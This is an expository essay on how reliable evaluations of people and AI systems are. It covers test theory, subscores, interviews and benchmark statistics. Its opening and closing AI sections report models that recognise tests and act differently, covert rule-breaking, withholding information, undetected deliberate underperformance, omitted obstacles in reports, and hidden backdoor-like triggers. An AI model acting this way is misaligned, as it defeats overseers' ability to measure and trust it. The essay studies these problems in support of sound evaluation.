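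The theorem shows only that this is possible, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility. He also trained a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters, to comply when its input openly indicated an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when the indication was open but behaved differently when the same intention was only implicit. This proves that someone can build such a model with ordinary training methods. Only measurements of real models can show how often developers produce one by accident.

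### How often models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to identify the evaluations. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use 83 per cent of the time. The figure for people was 92 per cent.

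Later results vary widely. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that OpenAI found in 2026 that its model GPT-5.2 recognised existing evaluations as tests 99.72 per cent of the time. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, has looked for comments about evaluation in models' written reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo found such comments in 43 per cent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast also reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

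These figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't form a simple trend. Counting written comments can also miss awareness that a model does not express. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra depends less on written reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may well be higher than 41 per cent.

OpenAI released the next version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on most tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

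Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the scores can't confirm it, because a model could become better at recognising tests and still behave the same way in them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses separate terms for recognising a test and acting on that recognition. *Verbalized metagaming* is a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, rather than only about the task. The name comes from tabletop games, where a player may choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result's intended meaning.

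Experiments provide evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. For OpenAI's o3, the rate in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in an evaluation. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common and that a lack of it made them more common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests, and it remains unclear how much would carry over to ordinary use.

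In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of evaluation awareness. The model was also able to underperform deliberately without detection when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities does not prove that a model lacks them.

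Making tests more like ordinary use can reduce these errors. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation recreates the conditions in which people use a model. Digital Today reports that this sharply reduced how often models recognised a test, and that the simulation accurately predicted the risk from most kinds of attack. The predicted risk differed from the risk in real use by a factor of ten or more in only one case. This is encouraging evidence that behaviour in a realistic test usually resembles behaviour in use, although OpenAI was testing its own models.

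Santos-Grueiro proves a bound that helps explain why realism matters. If test and use are equally likely, the probability of any response can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information the input carries about which one the model is in. I is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. For example, if I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

If the best possible guesser, with access to all the model's input, could tell test from use only 52 per cent of the time, no response could be more than 4 percentage points more common in use than in the test. An evaluator cannot establish that 52 per cent limit by showing that today's models guess badly, because a later model may detect signs that they miss. Even a 4-point difference may be too large for some purposes, since a harmful response that never appeared in the test could still occur in 40,000 out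 of every million conversations.

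## How reliable evaluations of people are

A student will seldom get the same score on two equivalent tests, even without special preparation. Francis Edgeworth and Charles Spearman began to analyse this variation around the end of the nineteenth century, using methods developed for errors in physical measurement. The resulting *classical test theory* explains why a long examination can rank people reliably by total score, while the scores on its individual parts often reflect little more than chance.

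### True scores and errors

The theory treats a person's observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Mislevy (1995) explains in *Test Theory Reconceived* that a person's true score is the score she could expect across the whole domain of tasks that the test samples. Each question draws on different skills in different people, and the total reflects only their general tendency to answer correctly. People in very different states can therefore have the same true score.

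If errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The *reliability coefficient*, ρ, is the share that comes from true scores:

ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X)

Nobody can observe a true score, but an examiner can estimate ρ by giving the same people two *parallel* tests, which have the same true scores and equally large, unrelated errors. The correlation between the two sets of scores equals ρ. The typical size of an error, called the *standard error of measurement*, is then

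SEM = σ(X) × √(1 − ρ)

If a test has a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of 0.90, its standard error is about 32 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a person's score will be within 32 points of her true score about two-thirds of the time, and within 62 points 95 per cent of the time. When two people are compared, both scores contain errors, so the standard error of the difference is larger, at about 45 points. A gap of 50 points between two applicants is therefore weak evidence about which has the higher true score.

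Very high and very low scores also tend to be farther from the average than the person's true score. If the average is 500 and the test's reliability is 0.90, the best estimate of the true score of someone who scores 700 is 500 + 0.90 × 200, or 680. More people have true scores a little below 700 than a little above it, so someone who scores 700 is more likely to have had good luck than bad.

Reliability depends on who takes the test. Suppose a university gives this test only to applicants with similar records, whose scores have a standard deviation of 50. The standard error is still 32 points, but the reliability falls to 0.60, because the true differences among the applicants are smaller.

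More than a million people a year take the ASVAB, the US military's enlistment test. Scores on four of its nine subtests make up the total that decides whether someone may enlist. Sinharay and Feinberg (2024), in the *Introduction* to their book *Subscores*, put the reliability of that total between 0.94 and 0.97, and that of the individual subtests at around 0.8. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, those figures imply a standard error of 17 to 24 points for the total and about 45 points for a subtest.

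### The price of detail

The Spearman-Brown formula explains the gap. Suppose a test consists of k parallel parts, each with reliability ρ₁. A person has the same true score on every part, so adding the parts multiplies the variance of the true scores by k². The errors are unrelated and partly cancel, so their variance grows only k times. The reliability of the whole test is therefore

ρ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

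An examiner can also work backwards. If a 60-item test has a reliability of 0.90, and she cuts it into six parallel parts of ten items, each part has a reliability of

ρ₁ = 0.90 / (6 − 5 × 0.90) = 0.60

If each part of the test has its own scale with a standard deviation of 100, the standard error of a score on that part is 63 points. The test writer would need 60 items per part, or 360 in all, to give every part a reliability of 0.90.

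A long test would be wasteful if only a total score were needed, because each added item improves reliability less than the one before. In an example from Sinharay and Feinberg, each item has a reliability of 0.15. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten such items have a reliability of 0.64, 30 have 0.84, 60 have 0.91 and 90 have 0.94. They compare the problem to the 2020 US census, which cost $14.2 billion and counted 331,449,281 people. A statistician could predict that total to within 0.15 per cent in an hour by fitting a curve to earlier census totals. The government pays for the full count because it also needs figures for about 11 million small blocks.

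The figure of 0.60 even flatters a detailed report, because readers use a profile to compare its parts. They want to know whether a student is better at algebra than at geometry. If two parts have equal standard deviations, equal reliabilities ρ₁ and a correlation of r, the reliability of the difference between them is

(ρ₁ − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose the algebra and geometry parts of a test each have a reliability of 0.60, and their true scores correlate at 0.85. The observed scores then correlate at 0.85 × 0.60, or 0.51, and the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.18. Most of the variation in apparent strengths and weaknesses is therefore measurement error, and all of it would be if algebra and geometry were the same skill.

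### How often subscores add anything

A *subscore* is a score on one part of a test. Haberman's *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005; journal version 2008) proposed guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. An examiner can estimate a student's true score in geometry from the geometry questions alone or from the total score. Under Haberman's criterion, the geometry subscore adds value only if it gives the more accurate estimate. The measure of accuracy is the proportion by which an estimate reduces the average squared error, compared with assuming that every student is average. For an estimate from the subscore, that proportion equals the subscore's reliability.

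A test's total score can estimate a person's true score on one part better than the score on that part does, because the total includes many more answers and people who are good at one part of a subject are usually good at the rest. Suppose a test has six parts, each with a reliability of 0.60, and the true scores on any two parts correlate at 0.85. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, using the total reduces the squared error for any one part by 78 per cent, while using the part's own score reduces it by 60 per cent. The part's own score would be the better estimate only if the true scores correlated at less than about 0.63.

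Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the criterion to a test for prospective primary-school teachers. It has 30 questions in each of four subjects. The figures are the proportional reductions in squared error:

| Subject | Estimate from the subscore | Estimate from the total | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
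| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics meets the criterion. A candidate's total score is a better indicator of how much science she knows than her science score is.

To examine shorter profiles from the same test, Sinharay and colleagues divided its mathematics and science questions into three roughly parallel forms, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 384 candidates got 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which seems to show clearly that they needed help with science. On the second form, 68 per cent of them again did better in mathematics, but 16 per cent got equal scores and 15 per cent did better in science. Only 12 of the 384 got 8 and 4 again. Of the 373 candidates who got 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, only 49 per cent did better in science on the second,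 partly because most people found the science questions harder.

In 2010 Sinharay surveyed 25 tests in use and found that 16 had no subscores that added value. The other nine each averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and even in those only some of the subscores added value. His simulations suggested that for a subscore to add value, it needs roughly 20 questions, and the true scores on different parts of the test must correlate at less than about 0.85. Sinharay reported this while working for the Educational Testing Service, which produces many tests that report subscores.

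In a later and wider survey, *A Survey to Explore the Conditions under Which Subscores Have Added Value*, Sinharay and Feinberg use data from 36 testing programmes and describe successful attempts to build tests with valid and reliable subscores as "very rare indeed". *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method uses sample estimates without accounting for their sampling error. Sinharay (2019) offers statistical tests that help with close cases, such as the language arts values of 0.71 and 0.72.

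Students may still have distinct strengths, and ten questions may sometimes be enough to measure one. Sinharay and colleagues cite a personality inventory in which 30 scales of eight items each had an average reliability of 0.75. Each scale covered one narrow trait, whereas "mathematics" covers algebra, geometry, reading graphs and much else. Test designers who want useful subscores have to plan for them from the start, with enough questions on skills that differ from one another.

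When the questions are already fixed, an examiner can combine the subscore with the total, as in the last column of the table. Suppose a candidate gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total of 75. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from her mathematics score alone, 18.3 from her total alone, and 14.4 from both. The combined estimate is more accurate on average, but like ALEKS, it relies on other people's results and can be misleading for someone with an unusual profile.

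### Diagnosis with many answers and with few

*Cognitive diagnosis* means estimating which particular skills a student has from her answers. A program that collects answers over a whole year might support a detailed profile even if a short test cannot. Feng and colleagues tested this with an online mathematics tutor in Massachusetts in *Using Mixed-Effects Modeling to Analyze Different Grain-Sized Skill Models*. When a student got a question wrong, the tutor broke it into steps and asked about each one. A wrong answer to a question about the sides of two triangles could come from not understanding congruence, perimeters or equations, and the steps helped to show which.

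Feng and colleagues described the questions with 1, 5, 39 or 78 skills. They estimated each student's skills from her work with the tutor, then used them to predict her score on the state's eighth-grade test. They also tried the Rasch model, a standard method that gives each student a single ability. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the maximum score:

| Model | 2005, main questions only | 2005, with steps | 2006, with steps |
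|---|---|---|---|
| 1 skill | 14.91% | 13.00% | 19.37% |
| 5 skills | 14.06% | 12.85% | 19.14% |
| 39 skills | 15.29% | 12.41% | 15.10% |
| 78 skills | 17.75% | 12.09% | 14.70% |
| Rasch | – | 12.82% | 13.7% |

With the steps included, the 78-skill model predicted better than the one-skill model in both years. The skill labels evidently carried information, since a version that assigned them to questions at random did worse. But without the steps, the 78-skill model, the most detailed of the four, was the least accurate in 2005. The 447 students in that year's data had answered an average of 87 main questions each, little more than one per skill.

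The advantage of detail is also less clear than the comparison with the one-skill model suggests. In 2005 the improvement over that model was about a third of a point on a 34-point test. The Rasch model, which describes each student with one number, did almost as well as the 78-skill model in 2005 and better in 2006. Accuracy was measured on the total score, in which errors about separate skills can cancel out. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which individual skills their model estimates well. When two teachers assigned skills to 50 of the questions, they and the project's expert agreed fully on only 11.

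Most students also provide much less evidence. In *Exploiting Non-Interactive Exercises in Cognitive Diagnosis*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled 10,000 users of Junyi, an online mathematics platform, and found that nearly 90 per cent had fewer than 50 recorded answers. All four diagnostic models they tested predicted these students' answers less accurately than those of students who had answered more questions. Many earlier studies had dropped students with few answers from the data, which made diagnosis look more accurate than it would be for a typical user.

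Yao and colleagues' remedy is to guess how a student would answer questions she has not seen, assuming that she performs similarly on questions about the same concept. That assumption holds only moderately well, so one answer about a concept is a weak guide to the next. A student's results on two such questions matched about 71 per cent of the time on Junyi and about 64 per cent on the Massachusetts tutor.

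### What interviewers learn

An interviewer can follow up an interesting answer and see how a candidate reacts, so interviews may seem to escape these limits. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested how much this helps. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's average grade for a semester. Before predicting, each interviewer learned the student's previous average and that it was the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met.

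The interviewers fell into three groups. The first could ask anything, and the second could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The third had the same restriction as the second, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully. The interviewee instead answered yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise.

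None of the interviews broke down. Afterward, interviewers rated on a scale from 1 to 4 whether they had learned something valuable for their prediction. The average was 3.31 for those who received random answers, 3.00 for those who received truthful answers to the same kind of question, and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. These differences were not statistically significant, and they gave no sign that interviewers noticed when the answers stopped being informative.

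The interviews also made predictions worse. Predicted and actual grades correlated at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one, while students' previous grade average alone correlated at 0.65 with their actual grades. If the grades and predictions follow a normal distribution, predictions made after an interview would put two randomly chosen students in the right order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for predictions made without one.

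A second experiment supports the finding about confidence better than the finding that interviews reduce accuracy. Dana and colleagues showed 64 students recordings of interviews. Half the students watched an interview in which every answer was random, and 19 of those 32 later judged it genuine. But predictions were about equally accurate with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). When the researchers combined the two experiments, interviews still reduced accuracy. However, the first experiment used only five interviewees, and none of the interviewers was a professional.

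In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants, whom the school had rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of their first postgraduate year, they had done about as well as the students the school had originally chosen.

People can learn something about a person from very brief observations. In 1992 Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal combined 38 results from studies in which people watched less than five minutes of someone's behaviour and predicted an outcome. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39. People who watched for under half a minute did about as well as those who watched for four or five minutes.

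These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because many of the outcomes in Ambady and Rosenthal's review depended on the expressive behaviour that people were watching. A lecturer's manner in a short clip may predict how students will rate her, since they respond to the same manner all term, but it need not predict her own grades as a student. Interviewers could also still see and hear the manner of interviewees who gave random answers, so even those interviews contained some of the information that people use in brief observations.

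The value of an evaluation also depends on what else the evaluator knows. Suppose future grades correlate at 0.65 with previous grades and at 0.30 with an interviewer's impression, and the impression and previous grades correlate at 0.30. Adding the impression to previous grades with the best possible weighting raises the correlation with future grades only from 0.65 to 0.66. Weighting the two equally lowers it to 0.59, so an impression that contains real information can still make a decision worse.

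Interviews predict job performance better when they have more structure. In a *structured interview*, the employer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers by a common standard, so differences in scores depend less on what the interviewer happened to ask. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of research on hiring and estimated that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance, the highest figure for any common method, and unstructured ones at 0.19. Given two randomly chosen candidates, a structured interview would rank the better performer higher about 64 per cent of the time, and an unstructured one about 56 per cent.

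Earlier estimates were higher, at 0.51 and 0.38, because of how researchers corrected for *range restriction*. An employer can measure job performance only for people it has hired. If it hired them on their interview scores, the low scorers are missing, and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that reviewers had applied large corrections for this to every study. But in about 80 per cent of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by other means.

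Critics reply that range restriction can matter in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer was very selective and used a method that closely resembled the one under study. The dispute affects estimates of how well interviews predict performance more than it affects which kind of interview predicts it better, since structured interviews also predicted it better under the old corrections.

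### Why reliability is not validity

In classical test theory, a score's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, because errors in the score are unrelated to the outcome. With a reliability of 0.90 the limit is 0.95, and with 0.60 it is 0.77. High reliability does not guarantee that a score predicts the outcome. An employer could measure applicants' heights twice and get almost identical results, but in most jobs height would not predict who would do the work well.

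In classical test theory, the true score includes everything that repeats from one equivalent test to the next, whether or not the evaluator wants to measure it. This can include score inflation or a bias that evaluators share. If two interviewers at a law firm both favour people who play golf, they may agree closely about every applicant. Their ratings would then be highly reliable, even if both are wrong about who would make a good lawyer.

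To establish a test's validity, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the test. The American military once obtained unusually clean evidence of this kind. According to Sinharay and Feinberg, the psychologist John Flanagan persuaded its leaders to test every candidate for aviation training but ignore the scores and choose trainees as they always had. The scores accurately predicted who would complete the training. Because the military had not used the scores to select trainees, it could check the predictions for low scorers as well as high scorers.

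Few evaluators can ignore their own test in this way. Researchers have also examined subscores much less than total scores. Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence that subscores relate to anything outside the test. Their one exception was an unpublished 1981 study, in which subscores on a psychology exam were most strongly related to the number of courses people had taken in the relevant subjects.

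### What a score report can say about one person

The book chapter *How Are Subscores Reported?* tells the lightly fictionalised story of Daisy, a ten-year-old whose parents suspected a learning disability. She did very well in reading and vocabulary and was above average in mathematics at school. One of her assessments compared each subscore with her own overall performance, which made her mathematics look weak beside her reading. Her parents misread this as a comparison with other children and took it as proof of a disability. After they threatened to sue, the school gave her special accommodations.

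A responsible report states the group it compares a person with and how large the errors are. It can show each score as a range and explain that overlapping ranges mean similar performance. It can also give the number of questions in each part, since "40 per cent in geometry" may mean two correct answers out of five. Labels such as "low" and "average" are easier to read, but they hide how close a score was to the boundary and can be less reliable than the scores they are based on.

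If a subscore does not meet Haberman's criterion, the simplest option is to leave it out. Some testing organisations print it with a warning instead. The Educational Testing Service says on its reports for Praxis, a set of tests for American teachers, that category scores come from few questions and should not be used for decisions without considering their lack of precision. The warning is accurate, but a candidate who sees that she lost five marks in science and two in physical education may still decide to study science.

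Even a reliable test score supports only a qualified conclusion about one person. Suppose an examination has an average of 500, a standard deviation of 100, a reliability of 0.90 and a pass mark of 600, and a candidate scores 620. Examiners can report that she passed and that her score would probably have been somewhat different on another form of the test. If true scores and errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of her true score is 608, and the probability that it is at least 600 is only about 61 per cent. A second score of 620 on a parallel form would raise that probability to about 74 per cent, provided that practice on the first form had not improved her score.

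## How reliable evaluations of AI systems are

A person may do better on a second version of an exam because she practised on the first. An AI model with fixed weights won't improve this way, so an evaluator can test it on as many equivalent versions as her budget allows. An evaluator who works for the developer can also know the model's state far more exactly than an examiner can know a person's, but she may still be unable to predict how the model will behave.

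### What makes up an AI system's state

Evaluators usually report results under a model's name, but the results depend on everything that helped to produce the answers:

| Part of the state | What it includes | How it can change a result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set during training | Further training can add or remove an ability |
| Instructions | Text that the developer or user supplies before the task | A model told to be brief may skip a step it needs |
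| Tools | Search, a calculator or a way to run code | A model that multiplies badly can use the calculator |
| Memory | The conversation so far and notes from earlier ones | An old note may contain the answer |
| Sampling | The settings and random numbers that determine each token | The same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one |

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two ways to draw the boundary between the subject and the question. The subject can be the bare model, in which case instructions and search results are part of the question, or it can be the deployed system, which includes them. Either choice is workable, but a result for the bare model may not apply to a product that gives the same model new instructions and a web browser.

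Sampling matters because a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software picks one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called *temperature*, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model asked for 7 × 8 gives "56" a probability of 0.9 and "54" a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the answer is wrong one time in ten. At 0.5 it is wrong about one time in 82, and at 0 the software always picks "56".

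Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different responses. Servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. When the researchers rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 responses were the same.

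Tools and memory also affect what the evaluator should record. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that a system's early actions can change what it encounters later. Two coding agents may both pass the final checks, one by finding the fault and the other with a fragile patch that nobody could review. An evaluator can tell them apart if she records the whole sequence of actions, but not if she records only the final result.

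### Knowing the weights without knowing the behaviour

A developer can read every weight in a model exactly. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, fits in a 140-gigabyte file that she can copy without error. Laufer and colleagues' claim concerns what someone can learn through limited interaction, but she can learn the weights without any interaction. The claim therefore doesn't limit her knowledge of the weights, which are the largest part of the model's state.

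But the developer can't tell from the file what the system will do. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for the AI company Anthropic's research on the inside of models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The developer can find out how the model responds to any one prompt by running it, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and she can run very few of them.

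A teacher may know that a student can multiply while knowing almost nothing about the state of the student's brain. Conversely, an AI developer may have a perfect copy of a model's weights but no proof that the model will multiply correctly tomorrow. She lacks a way to infer the model's behaviour from its weights, and more access wouldn't provide one.

Evaluators can also struggle to draw conclusions about a company, rather than a set of weights, even when they can see a lot of its data. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, saw extensive non-public data when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure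 about it.

### What a benchmark score establishes

Limited testing gives good estimates of average performance. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.9 points. The margin is wider if questions share material, as in the reading test with 74 passages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that accounting for such groups of questions more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

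Testing two models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose one scores 90 per cent and the other 88. If they answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If they answered the same 1,000 questions and their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to 1.9 points, just under the gap.

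An evaluator can also ask each question several times. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and r the number of times she asks it. The variance of the score is then

[variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / r] / n

Suppose a model always answers one half of a large pool of questions correctly and has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of the others right. Asking 1,000 questions from the pool once each gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and asking each of them ten times reduces it to 0.42. Further repetition cannot reduce it below 0.32, because the evaluator has still seen only 1,000 questions from the pool.

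Repeated testing also shows that a model consistently does better on some questions than on others. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) analyses 50 answers by a small model, Qwen3-8B, to every question in six benchmarks. When the researchers randomly split the answers into two groups, the questions' success rates in the two groups had a rank correlation of at least 0.85.

An evaluator who wants only an overall score may need very few questions. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI safety with 4,985 questions. An adaptive method that chose the most informative questions reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 31, while 50 questions chosen at random did not reach that level. Across 22 benchmarks and 172 models, similar methods recovered scores to within 2 per cent using between 1 and 18 per cent of the questions.

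As with tests of people, that reliability depends on which group is tested. If the models' scores varied half as much and the errors stayed the same size, the same 31 questions would have a reliability of only 0.80. The 31 answers may show how safely a model behaves overall, but they don't show which of the other 4,954 requests it would wrongly comply with.

A precise score can still be wrong if the test is faulty. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, had faults such as unclear wording or a wrong answer in the key. In one case the marking accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". After revision, the model DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent, moving it from ninth of eleven to second. Removing the faulty questions could have raised the score to at most 88.7 per cent, so something else, perhaps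 corrected marking of the rest, must have contributed. Adding more questions of the same kind would not have exposed these faults, and it doesn't expose contamination either.

### A few numbers that summarise many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this to place models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the score as

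1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a benchmark's slope were 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty would be expected to score 73 per cent, and a model 20 points above it would be expected to score 88 per cent. The method closely resembles the Rasch model for students. Anson Ho and colleagues describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

The method works because a few dimensions account for most of the differences between models' scores. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, analysed the scores of dozens of openly available models on standard benchmarks. One dimension explained about 80 per cent of the variance, and three explained about 97 per cent. In 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham found that the next pattern after general capability separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced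 mathematics, many of them Anthropic's Claude models, from the rest.

This is useful evidence for anyone choosing a model, because a few results can predict many others. But the 97 per cent refers to differences in average scores. Averaging over many questions hides most of a model's peculiarities, and the models ranged from very small to very large, which makes general capability look more important than it would among models of similar ability. Two models with the same three numbers can still fail on different questions, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses would hardly affect any of the scores.

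### Right once and right every time

Two models can have the same average score but differ greatly in reliability. A model that always answers half the questions correctly and has an 80 per cent chance on each of the others scores 90 per cent on average. A model that always answers nine-tenths of the questions correctly and always fails the rest gets the same score. If the evaluator asks every question five times and counts only those answered correctly every time, the first model's score drops to about 66 per cent, while the second's stays at 90 per cent.

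Even a model that is equally likely to answer every question correctly will score below its average when it has to be right every time. If it has an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each try, it will get five in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different properties, and which one matters depends on the use. At the same success rate per step, the model will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time.

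Consistent answers to repeated questions can also hide contradictions. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares AI models with people on survey questions, a model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93 per cent of the time, but contradicted itself on about 21 per cent of opposing personality items, such as whether someone is outgoing and whether they are reserved. An evaluator who only repeated questions would have found Scout more consistent than people are.

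### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

All these estimates assume that the test resembles the intended use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates what can happen when it doesn't. One example is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow, although a driver in a snowy region may encounter it on nearly every trip.

Call the inputs on which the system behaves differently *triggers*. They make up a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of inputs in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that responds identically to everything except triggers. L is the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates on triggers and on other inputs. For any method of estimating the failure rate in use from m test inputs, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

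(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the probability that the test contains no trigger. Without a trigger, the two models produce the same record, so the evaluator must give both the same estimate. Since their true failure rates differ by at least δL, that estimate is off by at least δL/2 for at least one of them.

Suppose she uses 1,000 test inputs, triggers make up 1 in 10,000 inputs in testing and 1 in 5 in use, and the unsafe model fails on every trigger and on no other input. The chance that her test contains no triggers is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent. The bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, so her estimate of the failure rate for one of the models must be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

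The evaluator's expected error is larger than the bound. In this case the safe model never fails in use and the unsafe one fails 20 per cent of the time. After a test without triggers, her safest estimate is 10 per cent, which is wrong by 10 points whichever model she has. Her expected error is then about 0.09, twice Srivastava's figure, because a step in his proof loses a factor of two. An evaluator who reported the observed failure rate would usually report zero, which is wrong by 20 points for the unsafe model.

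The result depends on several assumptions:

- She draws the test inputs independently and sees only the outputs.
- She has no inputs from actual use.
- The two models behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger.
- She can't rule out either model before the test. The bound applies to whichever model her method handles worse.

Srivastava also assumes that the two models never give the same output on a trigger. This helps the evaluator, who could then distinguish the models with a single trigger.

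A longer test would help. With about 30,000 inputs, the evaluator would have a 95 per cent chance of including a trigger, and the bound would fall to 0.0025. Testing on inputs from actual use would help far more, because the unsafe model would fail on about 200 out of 1,000 of them. The mismatch between testing and use causes most of the problem, and an evaluator who thinks of a condition that will arise in use, such as snow for a car, can test for it.

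Srivastava has a separate bound for evaluators who choose their inputs, but in this case it is only about 0.00002. To defeat every possible choice of inputs, he scatters the triggers at random, which makes them as rare in use as in testing. He uses cryptography to make them common in use. If only someone with a secret key can construct a trigger, the people using the system could activate the fault every time, but no feasible test would ever find it. This result relies on a standard but unproved assumption about cryptographic functions.

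Srivastava also proves that looking inside the model can remove the difficulty. But his theorem assumes that the evaluator can draw inputs from actual use and see how often the model fails on them. She could then estimate the failure rate by ordinary sampling, using 738 inputs for a margin of 5 points, without looking inside the model.

He acknowledges that he chose the models to be as difficult as possible, and that the bounds don't imply that typical models have such triggers. But the bounds do show that black-box tests alone can't provide a guarantee, unless the evaluator has some other reason to think the test covers the situations that matter.

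In a related result about abilities, Mahran proves that passing a test sets a lower limit on what a system can distinguish, but not an upper limit. Evaluators face this problem in practice when their tasks become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set an upper limit from the tasks and said it would need harder ones.

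### Searching for a hidden trait

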